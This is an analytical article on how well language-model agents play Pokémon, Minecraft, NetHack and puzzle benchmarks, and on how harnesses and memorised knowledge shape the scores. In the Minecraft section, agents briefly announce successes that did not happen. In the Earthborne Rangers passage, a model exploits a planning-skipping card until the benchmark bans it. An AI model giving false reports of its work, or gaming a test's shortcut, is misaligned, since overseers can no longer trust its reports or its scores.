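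The 19 minutes are also hard to reconcile with Hu's statement that the game never paused while the model was thinking, since the session lasted nearly seven hours. The emulator probably stood still for most of that time. Stopping the game makes little difference in Pokémon, where opponents wait for the player, but it would matter in an action game.

*SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly agents could reach goals in nine games. Playing Pokémon Blue from screenshots in the same harness, Opus 5 reached the first badge in 160,021 frames of game time, GPT-5.6 Sol in 283,474 and Grok 4.6 in 477,140. The human record is about 40,000. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, stalled near the start. So at least three other models can now play the opening of a Pokémon game from images. As recently as March, *The PokeAgent Challenge* had reported almost no progress without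 a specialised harness.

Hu's harness removed the maps and coordinates but kept the notes and summaries. The result shows that Fable 5 can see and navigate well enough to play, but not how long it could keep track of its progress without memory aids.

### What the model already knew

Hu was ready to publish the replication as a plain success before reading the log. At turn 78, just after choosing its first Pokémon, Fable 5 had written in its notes that it should go to Viridian City, collect "Oak's Parcel" from the shop and take it back to Professor Oak. The game first mentioned the parcel 141 turns later.

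There were other signs of prior knowledge of the game. The model correctly predicted that its rival would choose Charmander. Much later, it recognised a minor opponent on Route 3 from his opening line and tried to recall his team. The names on the screen were in Chinese, but it used the official English ones throughout its notes and reasoning.

Hu acknowledges that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches a decision. The parcel is still strong evidence that the model relied on memory, because the name could not have come from the screen. The model had been instructed not to, but it is hard to see how that instruction could have worked, since a player needs some prior knowledge even to recognise a health bar.

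Prior knowledge of Pokémon matters especially when the game is used to test long-horizon coherence. A player who doesn't know the game has to learn what to do next from conversations and remember it for hours. Fable 5 could fill in the next errand from what it already knew, even if its notes had left that errand out. Finishing the game is therefore weaker evidence that an agent can remember a plan it had to work out for itself.

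To test how much the knowledge helped, Hu ran the same model and harness on a Chinese version of Pokémon Crystal, which is set in another region, Johto. In 763 turns, Fable 5 never got past Route 29, the first road out of the starting town. In FireRed, it had crossed its first road in both directions and delivered the parcel by turn 278. Hu concludes that how fluently the model plays depends on how detailed its memory of the game is, and that vision cannot explain the difference because the model's vision was the same in both games.

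This conclusion goes further than the evidence. There was one run per game, and the Crystal session consisted of three playthroughs from the beginning, each about 250 turns long. The FireRed run had slow stretches too. Fable 5 had beaten the trainers in Viridian Forest by turn 679 but didn't reach the next city until turn 1,381, though it probably spent some of that time training. If Hu had restarted FireRed every 250 turns, that run might have looked stuck as well.

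The games also differ in ways unrelated to how well the model knows them. Crystal is an older game for a handheld with a smaller screen, so its pictures are coarser, and Route 29 may have a more confusing layout. Hu's log also contains evidence against the explanation from memory. Fable 5 got past the ledges on FireRed's first road by bumping into one and moving along it until it found the gap. The same method failed on Route 29. Remembering the plot would not have helped much in either place.

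The claim that Fable 5 remembers Johto less well also rests largely on how it played there, which is what the claim is supposed to explain. A better test would be to question the model about both games without letting it play, then check whether its answers predict its progress. An even better test, which Hu plans to do, is to run the same harness on a map that the model can't have memorised.

As another control, Fujinuma and colleagues paired Pokémon with Tuxemon, a little-known open-source game of the same kind. In both games, the agents edited a recording rather than playing live. Each received a complete sequence of button presses that reached the first gym, and had 200 turns to make it faster. Across ten models, the rank correlation between results on the two games was −0.18. The researchers infer that results on a popular game don't predict results on an unfamiliar one.

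Ten models are too few to establish that. The 95% interval for the correlation, by the usual approximation (z = artanh(r), standard error 1/√(n − 3)), runs from about −0.73 to 0.51, which includes a fairly strong positive relationship. No model improved the Pokémon recording by more than 1%, so the Pokémon ranking depends on tiny differences. It is more suggestive that four of the ten models never produced a Tuxemon recording that reached the gym, whereas every model improved the Pokémon recording at least slightly. But the two recordings came from different sources, and one may have been easier to edit without breaking it.

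Fable 5 used memorised knowledge of FireRed, but we don't know how much slower it would have been without it. Knowledge alone isn't enough to finish the game, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed when it spent days in Mt. Moon. Knowledge can also mislead a model. Fujinuma and colleagues note that Gemini 2.5 Pro expected to need tea where the version it was playing requires a soft drink.

### Games that models know less well

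Other tests reduce the role of memorised knowledge by using obscure, new or unexplained games. The harness still affects the scores, in some tests even more than in Pokémon.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, so the agent has to work out the rules by acting. The score compares the number of actions it needs with a human baseline. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the benchmark and 13.3% on its public games, which surprised OpenAI. The company found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew past 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out each game repeatedly.

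OpenAI kept the model's reasoning in the history and replaced the truncation with compaction. The score on the public games rose to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. Neither change gave the model information about the games, so the gain came from letting it use what it had already worked out. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

*Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from the makers of the Strands Agents software, reports an even larger difference. Claude Opus 5 had a text copy of the board, a searchable log of every move, and the ability to write and run scripts. Opus 5 completed every level and scored 99.95%, compared with 30.16% in the official harness. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.99% with a custom harness.

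These figures come from a company promoting its own product, and they may not be directly comparable. Strands Agents tested 25 games, the same number as the public demonstration games, which GPT-5.6 Sol's scores suggest are easier than the rest. Developers can also adjust a harness to public games until it works. Even so, the games are clearly within Opus 5's abilities. It wrote 734 scripts to solve them, and those scripts are the model's work even though the harness made them possible.

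Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* uses a relatively obscure board game in which a player explores a wilderness. An experienced human takes two to four hours to play through the tested section once. An agent plays it ten times and takes notes as it goes. Playthroughs are scored on up to 21 objectives, and only the better of the last two counts, so the test measures learning from experience as well as playing.

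At first, Epoch AI found little sign that models improved with practice. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, frontier models have averaged above the median human player and occasionally matched the best. Astra's scores jumped partly because it learned to exploit a card that lets players skip much of the planning, as the best human player had. Epoch AI then banned the card so that the test would measure more than the discovery of one trick. By October 2026, in one experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 was completing five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two.

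In August, Epoch AI compared compaction at 250,000 tokens with compaction only after a model had filled most of its context window. With the earlier compaction, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher and Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower, so the choice of setting changed the gap between them by about 25 points. Using the same setting for both models in order to be fair would therefore have favoured one of them.

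VideoGameBench gives models raw screenshots of well-known games that run in real time. Hu reports that the best models completed 0.48% of the games and between 0% and 0.9% of Pokémon Crystal, and contrasts these scores with Fable 5's badge. But Fable 5 earned that badge in FireRed. Like the earlier models, it did not get beyond the opening area of Crystal in Hu's harness, so the evidence of progress since VideoGameBench comes from FireRed, the game most familiar to the model. Hu's harness supplied much the same information as the benchmark, so comparing the two results doesn't show what a richer harness would have added.

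Prior knowledge of the game seems to have helped surprisingly little in Zork, a text adventure from 1977. *Playing With AI* (Gerrits, 2026) found that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini completed less than 10% of the game on average in January. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored about 75 of 350 points. Neither more detailed instructions nor extended reasoning helped. Complete walkthroughs are easy to find online, so a game's presence in the training data evidently doesn't guarantee good play. These models are nearly a year old, and current ones would probably do better.

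One hobbyist avoided the problem of walkthroughs by writing a new text adventure in April 2026. It has ten rooms, three keys and a crank that turns a distant room. Over four months, the hobbyist added to the agent's harness a map tool, a record of causes and effects, and a step that made the agent state and revise its hypotheses. Opus 5 was the first model to finish the game, taking 76 turns compared with 48 for perfect play. Fable 5 had earlier solved the rotating room in two of three trials but had not finished the game. The hobbyist changed the harness the night before Opus 5's success, so we can't tell how much the new model contributed to the improvement.

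The table lists the cases where researchers changed the harness or its settings and reported the effect. It includes SuperTux, an open-source platform game in *SpeedrunBench*. In SuperTux, agents again edited a recording of button presses.

| Test | Model | Change to the harness | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, public games | GPT-5.6 Sol | Keeps earlier reasoning, compacts old history | 13.3% to 38.3% |
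| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | Adds files, a log of moves and scripts | 30.16% to 99.95%, though the games may differ |
| Earthborne Rangers | GPT-5.5 | Compacts history earlier | 13.3 points higher |
| Earthborne Rangers | Claude Fable 5 | Compacts history earlier | 11.9 points lower |
| SuperTux | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Lets the agent test up to 200 versions per turn | 9,428 frames to 1,847 (lower is better) |
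| Zork | ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini | Adds detailed instructions | No improvement |

The largest gains came from letting the agent keep a usable record or test its ideas. The exception is Zork, where the change only added instructions. A longer explanation of the game wouldn't fix the problem Gerrits found, which was that the models repeated failed actions and did not learn from earlier attempts, even though they had the conversation history.

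OpenAI points to a recent success outside these benchmarks, a demonstration by Ethan Mollick in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2. The game was released after the model's training data ended, so the model can't have memorised the challenge, although it would have learned a lot about the general style of play from the first Slay the Spire.

GPT-6 Astra finished Portal, a three-dimensional puzzle game from 2007, in about 24 hours and 3,336 tool calls, at a listed cost of $571.18. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that the harness paused the game while Astra thought and supplied the character's position along with screenshots. CozyBlaze, the enthusiast who ran the test, cautions against treating it as a benchmark. Solutions to Portal's puzzles have been online for years, so the run is better evidence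 that Astra can act accurately in three dimensions than that it can solve the puzzles unaided.

### Should a test use a thin harness?

Bradshaw has argued that Pokémon is a good test only if models can manage it "mostly on their own without specialized tools". Otherwise, an engineer who notices that the model gets lost can raise the score by adding a map, without changing the model. ARC-AGI-3's designers similarly chose a generic harness to make the models' weaknesses visible and keep the comparison fair.

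OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings that people use in practice, including retained reasoning and compaction. It has an interest in this, since those settings tripled its model's score, but the argument is good. Companies train models to work with a history of their own reasoning, and a harness that deletes that history creates a difficulty that users would rarely encounter. People who build agents for real work also add tools when they see an agent fail, so a result from a well-designed harness may be the better guide to what an agent can do for them.

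Even a thin harness affects results, as Epoch AI's comparison of compaction settings shows. Epoch AI compromises by providing little beyond notes and a few basic tools, but letting each model use its developer's compaction method. It turned down outside auditors' suggestion to make agents reorganise their notes regularly, because it wants to know whether they do so unprompted.

When judging sustained goal pursuit, the kind of help probably matters more than the amount. A hint about where to find a key removes part of the task. With notes, a log or the ability to run code, the agent must still decide what to record and how to use it, so these aids interfere much less with the test. Zhang's map is somewhere in between, because it contained only what Gemini had already seen, but Gemini didn't have to decide to write any of it down.

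The most direct way to measure how much the model and the harness each contribute would be to run several models through a whole game in several harnesses, repeating each combination. Nobody has done this, because it would be expensive and because the people behind the Claude, Gemini and GPT streams each have free access to only one company's models.

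## How did language-model agents come to finish Minecraft?

Language-model agents finished Minecraft at least three times in September and October 2026 by killing the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. Three years earlier, the best-known such agent had reached the much earlier stage of making a diamond tool in only one run out of three. Better models explain much of the progress, but all three winning agents acted through software that carried out commands such as walking to a spot or crafting an item, rather than playing from the screen as people do. GPT-6 Astra made much less progress when it had to play from the screen.

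### From bare hands to the dragon

A player starts with nothing in a randomly generated world. The player gathers wood to make a pickaxe, which can mine stone. A stone pickaxe can mine iron, and an iron one can mine diamonds. The player also needs obsidian, a rock that forms where water meets lava, to build a portal to a second dimension called the Nether.

In the Nether, the player has to find a fortress and kill blazes, flying monsters that drop rods. The player turns the rods into powder and combines each portion with an ender pearl, dropped by tall, teleporting creatures called endermen, to make an Eye of Ender. A thrown eye flies towards the nearest stronghold, an underground building with a portal to a third dimension, the End. The portal opens once all twelve slots in its frame hold an eye. The dragon lives in the End, where ten crystals on obsidian pillars keep restoring its health.

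Guides to Minecraft are common online, so a model's training data can include this whole chain, but not the location of anything in a new world. Progress is also easier to lose than in Pokémon, where a badge is permanent. A player who dies in Minecraft reappears at their bed but normally drops everything they were carrying. Dropped items vanish after about five minutes, and a fall into lava can destroy items that took hours to collect.

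### Playing from the screen or through code

Systems other than language models were the first to get far in Minecraft using screen images. According to Gizmodo's *An AI Learned to Play Minecraft, and It's Actually Pretty Good*, OpenAI paid contractors to record about 4,500 hours of play along with every key press. OpenAI used the recordings to train a network that inferred key presses from video, which let it train a player on a much larger collection of unlabelled online videos. That player could craft diamond tools, a task that takes a skilled human 20 minutes or more, or about 24,000 actions. Google DeepMind's Dreamer later collected diamonds without any human recordings. According to *Google's AI Is Getting Really Good at Minecraft* (Shibu, 2025), Dreamer learned by trial and error over nine days, in worlds that the researchers reset every half hour.

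In autumn 2026, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, streamed GPT-6 Astra playing Minecraft for 141 hours. Beebom's *GPT-6 Astra Spent Hours Farming Potatoes in Minecraft* (2026) reports that Astra built a partly automatic farm for killing blazes and put six blaze rods and three ender pearls in a chest. A Creeper, a monster that explodes, then destroyed the chest, along with the materials for three of the twelve eyes. Astra spent the next several hours growing potatoes.

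Astra's notes show how much trouble it had recognizing objects on the screen. One reminder was that a tall green object was sugar cane, not a Creeper. Another was not to spend another night chasing dark pink pixels, which were pigs. Vals AI said that no AI system had ever got further in Minecraft. That can be true only of agents that play from the screen, because agents that play through code had won the game.

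Most agents that play through code use Mineflayer, an open-source library for controlling Minecraft characters with JavaScript programs. A program can read the player's position, health, inventory and surroundings, and make the player walk, dig, craft or attack. The model therefore doesn't have to recognize objects such as Creepers or sugar cane on screen. It also has to be called far less often, because one short program can walk the player to a place and mine all the iron nearby. A language model that takes several seconds per call could hardly choose 24,000 actions one by one in 20 minutes.

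Some tasks are hard even with code. In *MineCEraft* (Lee, Sidhu and colleagues, 2026), which tests building in Minecraft, three models from late 2025 scored between 50% and 56% for getting the shape of a structure right, while humans scored 99%. This weakness matters less for killing the dragon, which requires very little precise building.

### Voyager and the diamond tools

Voyager (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) was the best-known early agent to play Minecraft through Mineflayer. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 with text input only and divided the work between separate model calls.

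One language-model call proposed the next task, based on the player's inventory, surroundings, health and record of completed and failed tasks. The researchers called this the automatic curriculum. Its standing instruction was to discover as many different things as possible without attempting anything too hard yet. A second call wrote a program for the task. The harness ran the program in the game and returned any error messages and feedback, such as how many iron ingots were still missing for a piece of armour.

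A third call then checked whether the player had completed the task and, if not, suggested a correction. GPT-4 rewrote the program and tried again. After four failed rounds, Voyager moved on to another task. If the player had completed the task, the harness stored the program in a skill library, indexed by a numerical representation of its description. For each new task, the harness gave GPT-4 the five most relevant programs, which it could use to build larger ones.

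In 160 rounds of writing and running a program, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the agents the researchers compared it with. It made iron tools in all three runs, after 21 rounds on average, and a diamond tool in one, after 102 rounds. Replacing the curriculum with a random one cut the number of items by 93%, and removing the self-check cut it by 73%.

The evidence for the skill library is a little weaker. One of three runs with the library produced a diamond tool, and none of three did without it, which is almost no evidence. A second test was more informative and showed that the library mainly saved time. Voyager started in a new world with an empty inventory and had four tasks, such as making a diamond pickaxe or a compass. With the library, it succeeded in all twelve attempts and averaged 18 to 21 rounds, depending on the task. Without it, Voyager succeeded in eleven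 but averaged 26 to 36 rounds.

The model calls that set Voyager's tasks and checked its results also made mistakes. The curriculum sometimes set a copper sword as a goal, though the game had no such item, and the self-check once failed to count spider string as proof that the player had beaten a spider.

A more basic limitation of Voyager as a test of sustained goal pursuit is that its main experiment had no fixed goal. The curriculum picked whatever task looked feasible next, and the agent could drop a task that didn't work, whereas an agent that has to kill the dragon can't drop the tasks that goal requires.

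*VoyagerVision* (2025), which builds on the same design, notes that the curriculum's prompt focused on resources from wood to diamond. Later agents in this line of work had better planners and memories, but their long-horizon results also centred on tools that a player can make without leaving the first dimension, in effect up to diamond tools (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026, *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*).

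### Four agents and one paragraph of instructions

A paper by Faldor, Singh and Raileanu of Google DeepMind describes the run that went from an empty inventory to the dragon with the least Minecraft-specific help. They placed four agents, named janesick, gyldenia, auratian and bulicame, in a randomly generated world on Easy difficulty. Each was a general-purpose coding agent running on Gemini 4 Argon, with its own character.

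The game instructions were a single paragraph that set the goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, allowed any means within the rules of survival mode, and left the players to decide how to share the work. The researchers provided no strategy, route or ready-made functions beyond Mineflayer and its path-finding plugin. The agents also had the same general instructions as in any other environment, which were to check the results of their actions, build reusable tools, record lessons in a shared memory and report honestly.

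Each agent wrote a short program, ran it, read the text output and wrote the next one. Half of the programs finished within 33.5 seconds. The agents talked through the game's chat and could read one another's notes. When an agent's history grew too long, the harness compacted it, and agents were instructed to save anything they would still need, such as unfinished work and next steps.

The team won after 27 hours and 14 minutes. By then it had made about 24,000 model calls, run 2,783 programs, exchanged 229 chat messages and died 605 times. The four players had processed 1.35 billion tokens of input, most of it repeated text that the system could reuse cheaply. This cost about $520 at Google's introductory prices, or $1,040 at the standard price.

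The early game went quickly. Ten minutes after the first program, janesick proposed a division of labour, and auratian suggested a different one within a minute. The team soon settled into roles: gyldenia gathered supplies, bulicame mined diamonds, janesick made iron tools and auratian prepared the portal. They lit the Nether portal after 1 hour and 42 minutes.

In the Nether, three of the agents built shelters with ceilings two blocks high. Endermen teleport towards a player who looks at them, but they are too tall to fit under these ceilings, so the agents could attack from inside. The agents had stored 15 pearls after about five and a half hours of play. Astra, which played from the screen, had collected three in a much longer run.

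Getting blaze powder home took more than six hours. At one point janesick burned to death while carrying twelve portions of it, and a fireball from a Ghast, a flying monster, destroyed another pile of items.

### Triangulating the stronghold

A single throw of an Eye of Ender gives only the direction of the stronghold, but two throws from different places give two lines that should cross near it. Experienced players know this method, and it was probably in the model's training data, but janesick had to turn it into a working program. The program threw an eye and recorded its position every 50 milliseconds to get an accurate direction.

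Seen from above, each throw has a starting point (x, z) and a direction (u, v) of length 1. If t is the distance travelled along a line, the two lines cross where

x₁ + t₁u₁ = x₂ + t₂u₂

z₁ + t₁v₁ = z₂ + t₂v₂

These two equations have two unknowns, t₁ and t₂. Solving for the first gives

t₁ = [(x₂ − x₁)v₂ − (z₂ − z₁)u₂] / (u₁v₂ − v₁u₂)

The program checked that the lines weren't parallel before dividing, since parallel lines would make the denominator zero. The first throw started at (17.5, −164.5) and had the direction (0.324, −0.946). The lines crossed about 1,280 metres along it, at (432, −1376). The portal room was at (463, −1406), 43 metres from the crossing point.

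Acting through code made the stronghold easier to locate. A player at a screen has to judge the eye's flight by sight or read angles from a display, while janesick could sample exact coordinates and calculate the stronghold's position in the same program. The hard part of this milestone was collecting the materials and getting them to the stronghold.

### Fourteen hours with the dragon

The team lit the End portal after 13 hours and 17 minutes, not quite halfway through the run. The agents spent nearly all the remaining time fighting the dragon, which killed them 69 times.

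At first, the agents mostly learned how to survive. Their programs could read the dragon's internal state from the game, including a number for its current phase of behaviour. Between attempts, the agents wrote rules, such as approaching the dragon only while it was perched and never waiting on the platform where players arrive. They also found that the dragon sometimes got stuck and that they could reset it by all leaving the End. Dying was the quickest way out, so after about 17 and a half hours all four players jumped into the void within six minutes of each other and respawned at their beds.

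The main problem, which none of these rules addressed, was that the dragon kept returning to full health. About 21 hours into the run, auratian pointed out that the crystals were healing it. It then worked out that the players could destroy them without a pickaxe by stacking dirt beside each pillar to climb up, punching the crystal, and digging back down by hand. Over the next 4 hours and 40 minutes, gyldenia destroyed six of the ten crystals and its teammates destroyed the rest. Thirty-nine minutes later, bulicame, down to 2.5 of its 20 health points, killed the dragon.

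Nearly eight hours passed between the lighting of the portal and auratian's message. Most guides to Minecraft explain what the crystals do, and Gemini 4 Argon has extensive knowledge of the game, so it very probably had this information all along but didn't use it. Models playing NetHack similarly ate rotten food that they could identify as dangerous. The habit of learning from each death may even have prolonged the problem, because a team can collect many good rules for surviving longer, such as one about the arrival platform, without investigating why the dragon is still at full health.

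### How the team recovered from its losses

The objective was probably the easiest thing for the agents to retain, because it was in their instructions, which compaction presumably did not change. It was harder to retain the details they needed to achieve it, such as where the chests were, who was carrying the eyes of ender and which methods had already failed.

The agents did much of this work through shared notes. After 19 minutes, gyldenia warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting function and explained how to avoid it. A helper function with the fix later appeared in 655 programs, written by all four agents. The team kept 42 helper functions available between programs, including one to keep a character afloat in water. More than half of all programs referred to a counter that made leftover code from an earlier program stop.

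The agents also wrote rules after losing items. After the Ghast destroyed the dropped items, auratian posted a lesson for everyone, and two minutes later janesick added the cause and a fix. Astra wrote a similar rule after the Creeper destroyed its chest, but it was playing alone and had to start collecting again. The Gemini agents could sometimes rescue one another's items before they vanished. When auratian drowned with all twelve Eyes of Ender, bulicame was eight metres away. Two agents told bulicame exactly where the eyes were and when they would disappear, and it picked them all up with two and a half minutes to spare.

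Having teammates also made false reports easier to catch. One second after burning to death, janesick announced that it was returning with twelve portions of blaze powder. Within three minutes, gyldenia pointed out the contradiction. A program written by auratian also announced a success that had not happened, because it sent the message whether or not it had succeeded, and auratian retracted the claim two minutes later. In Pokémon, by contrast, Claude's false notes about the Cinnabar Mansion persisted because Claude had nothing to check them against.

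The agents' success was partly due to the harness, because the general instructions asked them to keep notes, build tools and verify results. The researchers describe the agents' practices as emergent, and nobody told the agents to rescue items or take on roles. But we don't know whether they would have kept such good records unprompted. Epoch AI tries to find out with its board game.

A single run can't show which of these practices were necessary either. Teammates are not essential, because a Claude agent working alone had killed the dragon in September, although lone agents did not reach it in controlled experiments on memory in Minecraft.

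### How far the result goes

Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that the agents had information human players lack. Mineflayer reports blocks hidden behind solid rock and the dragon's internal state, and its plugin plans routes around obstacles. The researchers also say that playing from pixels with a mouse and keyboard remains much harder, and that the run tests whether an agent can turn what it already knows about Minecraft into working programs, not whether it can play a game it has never seen.

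Easy difficulty also helped, because monsters do less damage than on Normal or Hard and hunger can't kill a player. Even so, each player died about every 11 minutes on average. Infobae's *Gemini de Google logra terminar Minecraft después de 27 horas* (2026) lists the main causes as ordinary monsters (351 deaths), drowning (67), falls into the void (57) and lava (47). As we have seen, some of the falls were deliberate.

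The agents' programs were also unreliable, with 22% ending in an error. If errors were independent and any error ended the run, the chance of getting through 20 programs would be 0.78²⁰, or about 0.7%. The team got through 2,783 because an error usually set it back only a minute or so, and even a death rarely did serious harm. The run is therefore much better evidence that these agents can recover from mistakes than that they can avoid them.

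The result also comes from only one run. The researchers did not pick the best of many, because this was the first run they launched, but one success in one attempt is compatible with almost any success rate. The usual exact 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. The server restarted six times, which interrupted play for about 20 minutes in total.

The agents had access to web search, so they could have looked up how to win. The researchers report that none of the agents' programs made a network request, and that there is no mention of a web source in the programs, the chat, or the report of a fifth agent that monitored the run. This evidence is indirect, because an agent could have searched outside its game programs. Searching would probably have made little difference, since the model knew the game so well, and a search for how to beat the dragon would surely have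 brought up the crystals before hour 21.

### Two earlier wins with more help

Two community projects had reported dragon kills the month before. In the first, by AI Bengineering, a single agent running mostly on Claude Opus 5 killed the dragon on Normal difficulty using 37 high-level Minecraft tools. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* reports that the agent took under four hours and died only once.

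The engineer Ronak Malde built the second, which divided the work between two models. GPT-6 Astra made the plan and updated it in the background. Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe AI, chose each immediate action, such as moving, digging or attacking, and Mineflayer carried it out. Jev picks from a list of options instead of writing text, according to Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (2026). ASCII.jp's *AIがマイクラのラスボスを8分43秒で討伐* (2026) reports that Malde had chosen the world and the route in advance and that the system used known coordinates.

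| | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra and Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported date | October 2026 | 15 September 2026 | 20 September 2026 |
| Players | Four | One | One |
| Difficulty | Easy | Normal | Peaceful |
| Help with the game | Standard Mineflayer and path-finding | 37 high-level tools | Mineflayer, a chosen world and route, known coordinates |
| Time | 27 h 14 min | 3 h 56 min | 8 min 43 s |
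| Work by the models | About 24,000 calls, 2,783 programs | 388 tool calls | 35 calls to Astra, 131 to Jev |
| Deaths | 605 | 1 | No figure |
| Estimated cost | $520 | $93 | Under $1 |

The times are weak evidence of which model is best. Opus 5 played on a harder setting than the Gemini team and did far better, but its tools contained solutions to problems that the Gemini agents had to solve and debug themselves. Malde's system avoided almost all exploration and played on Peaceful, where ordinary monsters, the cause of more than half of the Gemini team's deaths, do not attack.

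GPT-6 Astra provides the clearest comparison because it played in two different setups. When it played from the screen, it failed to reach the dragon in 141 hours. When it planned with a known route and another model chose the actions, the two won in under nine minutes. Differences between frontier models can't plausibly explain so large a gap, so the result must depend mostly on what the agent had to do for itself.

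DeepMind describes its run as, to its knowledge, the first autonomous completion of Minecraft by AI agents, and limits the claim to agents without game-specific tools or a world chosen in advance. These qualifications matter because other programs have also finished the game. Briefly's *AI VTuber Neuro-Sama Finally Completes Hardcore Minecraft, But Some Aren't Happy* reports that an AI streaming character killed the dragon in a mode where death is final. A hobbyist said in Sportskeeda's *Minecraft Redditor uses bot to kill Ender Dragon* that their hand-written bot could already play the game from start to finish. The Gemini agents had to work out and repair their own plans as they played, including one that had been failing for almost eight hours, whereas a hand-written bot follows a plan its programmer has already worked out.

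## Why has NetHack been so hard for language models?

Nobody has reported a language-model agent winning NetHack, although agents have now finished both Pokémon and Minecraft. Scores have risen a lot since 2024, but the best published score for an agent's first attempt at a dungeon is about 26 on a scale where winning counts as 100. Agents used to lose mostly because they could barely move around the dungeon. With better models and harnesses they get much further, and more of their failures now come from poor preparation, which is very damaging in a game where death is final.

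### One life in an unfamiliar dungeon

NetHack draws its world in text characters. To win, the player has to fetch the Amulet of Yendor from a dungeon of more than 50 levels. The dungeon is different in each run and appears on the map only as the player explores. Players also have to discover what many objects do. A player may drink a potion, find that it causes paralysis, and then throw others of the same kind at enemies. A winning game takes tens of thousands of turns, and people usually need years to get good enough to win, even with online guides.

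The Gemini agents in Minecraft died 605 times and wrote rules based on many of those deaths. In NetHack, the first death ends the run. The formula pᵗ, which fits Pokémon badly, is therefore a better guide here if p is the chance of surviving one turn. To have even odds of surviving 50,000 turns, a player has to keep the average risk of death per turn below

ln(2) / 50,000 ≈ 1 in 72,000

Some parts of the game are more dangerous than others, and a good player reduces the danger by collecting armour, food and experience before going deeper. This preparation takes a long time and brings the player no closer to the Amulet on the map, so an agent has to remember the distant goal to see why the preparation matters.

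### How BALROG measures progress

NetHack's own score is a poor measure of progress towards winning. Players earn points for killing monsters, and new monsters keep appearing, so an agent can collect points on the easy upper levels indefinitely. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment*, published in ICLR Blogposts, points out that an agent that maximised this score perfectly would never finish the game.

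This is why Paglieri and colleagues based BALROG's progression score on human players' chances of winning instead. If d is the deepest dungeon level an agent reaches and x its highest experience level, which measures how strong the character has become, then

progression = max(P(win | d), P(win | x))

The researchers set the starting point to 0% and winning to 100%.

A progression of 12% doesn't mean that the agent has a 12% chance of winning, because the probabilities come from humans, who have usually prepared before they reach a deep level. An agent may have run down the stairs with almost nothing. The score also never falls, so an agent that dies immediately after reaching a new level keeps full credit for it. A weak player may therefore score best by rushing downwards, even though that is a poor strategy for winning.

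### The first results

In 2024, Paglieri and colleagues had thirteen models play five games of NetHack each. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, had the highest average score, at 1.57%. Seven models scored zero in every game. The best single run, by Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached dungeon level 3 and experience level 4.

The harness showed the models only a written description and a text map of the current level, along with their last 16 observations. They had no notes, so they had no record of any earlier event that had left no trace on the map. Some of the early failure was therefore probably due to the harness.

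Adding images of the game often made play worse. Across BALROG's games, GPT-4o's average score fell from 32% with text alone to 23% with text and images, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose slightly. The text-only average included one extra game, which had no images, but it is too small a part of the average to explain GPT-4o's fall. In NetHack, GPT-4o scored 0.37% with or without images, which is too close to zero to show an effect.

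In some failures, as with the rotten food, models had the relevant knowledge but did not use it when choosing an action. These failures had little to do with memory or sight. Models often walked up the stairs on the first level, which takes the player out of the dungeon and ends the game. When the researchers asked in a separate conversation what this would do, the models correctly answered that it would end the game. Models also died from overeating after the prompt had warned them against it.

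### A better harness for GPT-5.2

In *It's 2026. Can LLMs Play Nethack Yet?*, the blogger Kenny (2026) describes building a harness called Glyphbox to give a newer model a fairer chance at the game. The agent acted through Python code, with functions for finding paths and exploring automatically. It could also keep notes, and the harness gave it reminders.

GPT-5.2's best run reached dungeon level 10, for a progression of 12.56%. This was the best of 37 runs, and Kenny changed the harness during testing, so the runs don't measure one fixed system. The number of runs matters too. If one run in 37 gets that deep, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

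1 − (36/37)ⁿ

which is only about 13% for the five runs that BALROG normally uses. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 had a reported 6.96% in another harness, but with different harnesses and numbers of runs this says little about which model is better.

The agents still read the map poorly and sometimes waited for monsters that were not there. These are mainly failures of perception. Waiting can be a good decision when a monster is approaching, so an agent that waits for an imaginary one may be pursuing its goal sensibly but acting on a false belief.

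The agents' handling of food is more clearly a failure of sustained goal pursuit. They looked for food only once they were hungry, when there might be none nearby. A well-fed player has no immediate need to find food and must look thousands of turns ahead to see that the supply will run out. The agents also made little use of their notes, though a long game gives them plenty to record.

They also descended too fast, but whether this was a failure depends on the agent's goal. BALROG's standard prompt tells the agent to get as far as possible, and the score rewards depth, so an agent that dives may be pursuing its stated goal quite well. If the goal is to win the game, diving is short-sighted because it skips preparation the player will need later.

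### How much do the controls matter?

To throw a javelin in NetHack, a player has to enter the throw command, the javelin's inventory letter, and a direction. An agent makes thousands of small choices like this, and each takes a model call. Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, tested how much this holds agents back. They wrote 78 skills, which are small programs for jobs such as exploring, fighting or picking up armour. They ran 14 models with only single commands, with only skills, and with both.

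Average progression rose from 0.69% with single commands to 1.98% with skills, which are programs that carry out routine actions. GPT-5, the strongest model in the test, improved from 1.78% to 4.64%, and it reached dungeon level 4 in 84% of its games with skills, compared with 3% without them. The average cost of a game also fell from $50.41 to $6.44, because the programs made most of the moves. Much of the difficulty in the early levels therefore lay in carrying out routine actions.

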